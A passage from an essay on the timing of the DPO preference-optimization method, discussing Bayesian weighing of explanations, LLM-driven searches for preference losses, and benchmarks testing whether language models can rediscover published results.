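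The date of DPO also fits too many explanations. Late demand, better open models and a larger number of researchers all make 2023 more likely than 2020. Suppose DPO had a 30% chance of appearing in the first half of 2023 if late demand explains the timing, and a 20% chance if better open models do. Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should raise the probability of late demand only from 50% to 60%. If ten independent cases all favoured late demand by the same ratio of 3 to 2, its probability would rise to about 98%.

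That is the main reason to study many delayed ideas together. A researcher could list pairs of formulas that appeared in the same machine-learning paper, then record how long it took someone to combine each pair, including the combinations that proved worthless. Shorter delays in busy subfields would support the late-demand explanation, while shorter delays for authors who published in two fields would support Swanson's explanation. Choosing the pairs before checking the outcomes would also remove some of the hindsight.

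### Automated searches for preference losses

Language models offer another kind of evidence, because researchers can run the same search many times. Lu, Chan and colleagues used GPT-4 to look for better versions of the DPO loss. GPT-4 wrote each candidate loss as a short program. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with it, then gave GPT-4 the resulting score before it generated the next candidate. They tried about 100 losses this way.

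Several candidate losses scored slightly higher than DPO on MT-Bench, the dialogue benchmark that guided the search. One of them, DiscoPOP, a changing mixture of the logistic loss and an exponential loss, scored 7.92 out of 10, compared with 7.89 for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, which the search did not use, DiscoPOP won 13.2% of comparisons with GPT-4, and DPO won 11.2%. The candidate with the best MT-Bench score, 7.98, won only 10.7% on AlpacaEval 2, so the search had partly overfitted to MT-Bench.

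The information GPT-4 started with matters more to the history of DPO than the losses it found. Its prompt contained established losses, and every candidate took as inputs the log-probabilities of the winner and loser under the policy and the reference model. The inversion supplies those four numbers. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that the search replaces DPO's log-sigmoid with other functions. The search therefore explored alternatives to the part that DPO took from Bradley and Terry and did not change the inversion, which was DPO's new part.

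Newer searches have the same head start. In *AutoPref*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model design losses for training policies that solve routing and scheduling problems step by step. Solutions with lower objective values count as preferred. One program computes the loss for a pair of solutions, and another sets the pair's weight. The resulting losses beat the best hand-designed ones at every problem size tested. But the programs receive pairs and policy log-probabilities from the outset, and the researchers reject any loss that does not reverse direction when the winner and loser are swapped.

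*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) is closer to OpenAI's position in 2019, because its search starts from a reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, which is a relative of PPO without a value network. The system found better variants of GRPO, but each candidate needed a full training run, which limited how widely it could search. A similar search starting from PPO in 2019 might well have produced a better PPO, which is roughly what the people at OpenAI were also working towards.

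### Can a model rediscover a result?

A more direct test would be to give a model the earlier work and see whether it reaches the later result. In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) built such a test from more than 17,000 papers. For each paper, they identified two earlier works that it combined, gave a model summaries of both, and asked it for the new paper's main insight. Another model scored the answer from 1 to 10 for similarity to the paper's actual insight. Chelsea Finn, one of DPO's supervisors, is a co-author of *GIANTS*.

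Before reinforcement learning, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 4.75, which usually meant that it identified the right topic but missed the actual contribution. Google's much larger Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same. After reinforcement learning on papers from before July 2023, the small model scored 34% higher than Gemini on later papers, so the skill is partly learnable. But He-Yueya and colleagues deliberately gave the model the right pair of papers, and choosing that pair is much of the difficulty of making a discovery.

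Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, trained three small models to stop recalling 20 famous algorithms, one at a time. They then gave the models programming problems that required the missing algorithm, and varied how much help they provided. The table shows how many of the 20 algorithms each model recovered at least once in 128 attempts.

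| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6 | 9 | 16 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 10 | 13 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 11 | 14 | 20 |

Without a hint, all three models failed on nine algorithms. One was Strassen's method for multiplying matrices. Gemma never found it with a general hint either, but got it right in 88% of attempts when given the steps. With feedback on failed attempts, the Qwen thinking model succeeded more often but did not find any additional algorithms. This resembles the history of DPO, in which people could easily carry out a step they had not thought of. However, these models are small, and the training may not have removed all their knowledge of the algorithms. Even without hints, they were told what kind of algorithm to invent and how fast it had to be, while RLHF researchers had no such guidance.

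*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a stricter test that also removes the knowledge directly supporting a result. That would remove too much for DPO, because the question is why people who had the supporting knowledge did not take the last steps. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead restate landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's vocabulary. This makes recall harder, but the person writing the puzzle has again posed the question for the solver.

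The cleanest way to rule out recall is to test a model on results from after its training data end. *InquiTree* (2026) found that models did worse on papers from after their cutoff than on earlier ones. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) asked models to predict later discoveries and used another model to check the answers for names that the tested models should not have known. Findings about what models can't do go out of date quickly. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that by November 2026, AI systems were contributing to solutions of open scientific problems.

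The experiments in that November paper varied the share of facts that appear only once in a model's training data, and models with a higher share recovered more results from after their cutoff. Historians cannot run this kind of experiment, because they cannot repeat the years from 2019 to 2023 with one factor changed.

Rediscovery can happen without a planned test. According to *Kosmos* (2025), three findings by the AI research system of that name matched preprints or unpublished manuscripts that it had not looked up while running. Merton would have counted these as multiples, meaning independent discoveries of the same thing, unless the preprints were in the underlying models' training data.

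For DPO, the ideal test subject would be a capable model whose training text ends in September 2019. GPT-J and the first LLaMA came out before DPO and can't have been trained on it, but they are probably too weak for a failure to mean much. Training a new model on old text is feasible. *Introducing talkie* describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text from before 1931, and there is far more text from before 2020.

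Researchers could show such a model OpenAI's 2019 paper hundreds of times and vary the request. They could ask for any improvement, ask for a way to learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, or tell the model to solve the formula for the reward. If it often found DPO after the second request but almost never after the first, the field had lacked the right question. If it succeeded only after the third, the algebra was less obvious than it looks today. Training the model without the literature on inverse reinforcement learning would test whether that knowledge mattered.

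None of this would reveal much about whether investment in PPO or late demand delayed the idea, because a model has no career to advance and no training system to maintain. Testing those explanations would require comparing many delayed ideas, which no one seems to have done for machine learning.
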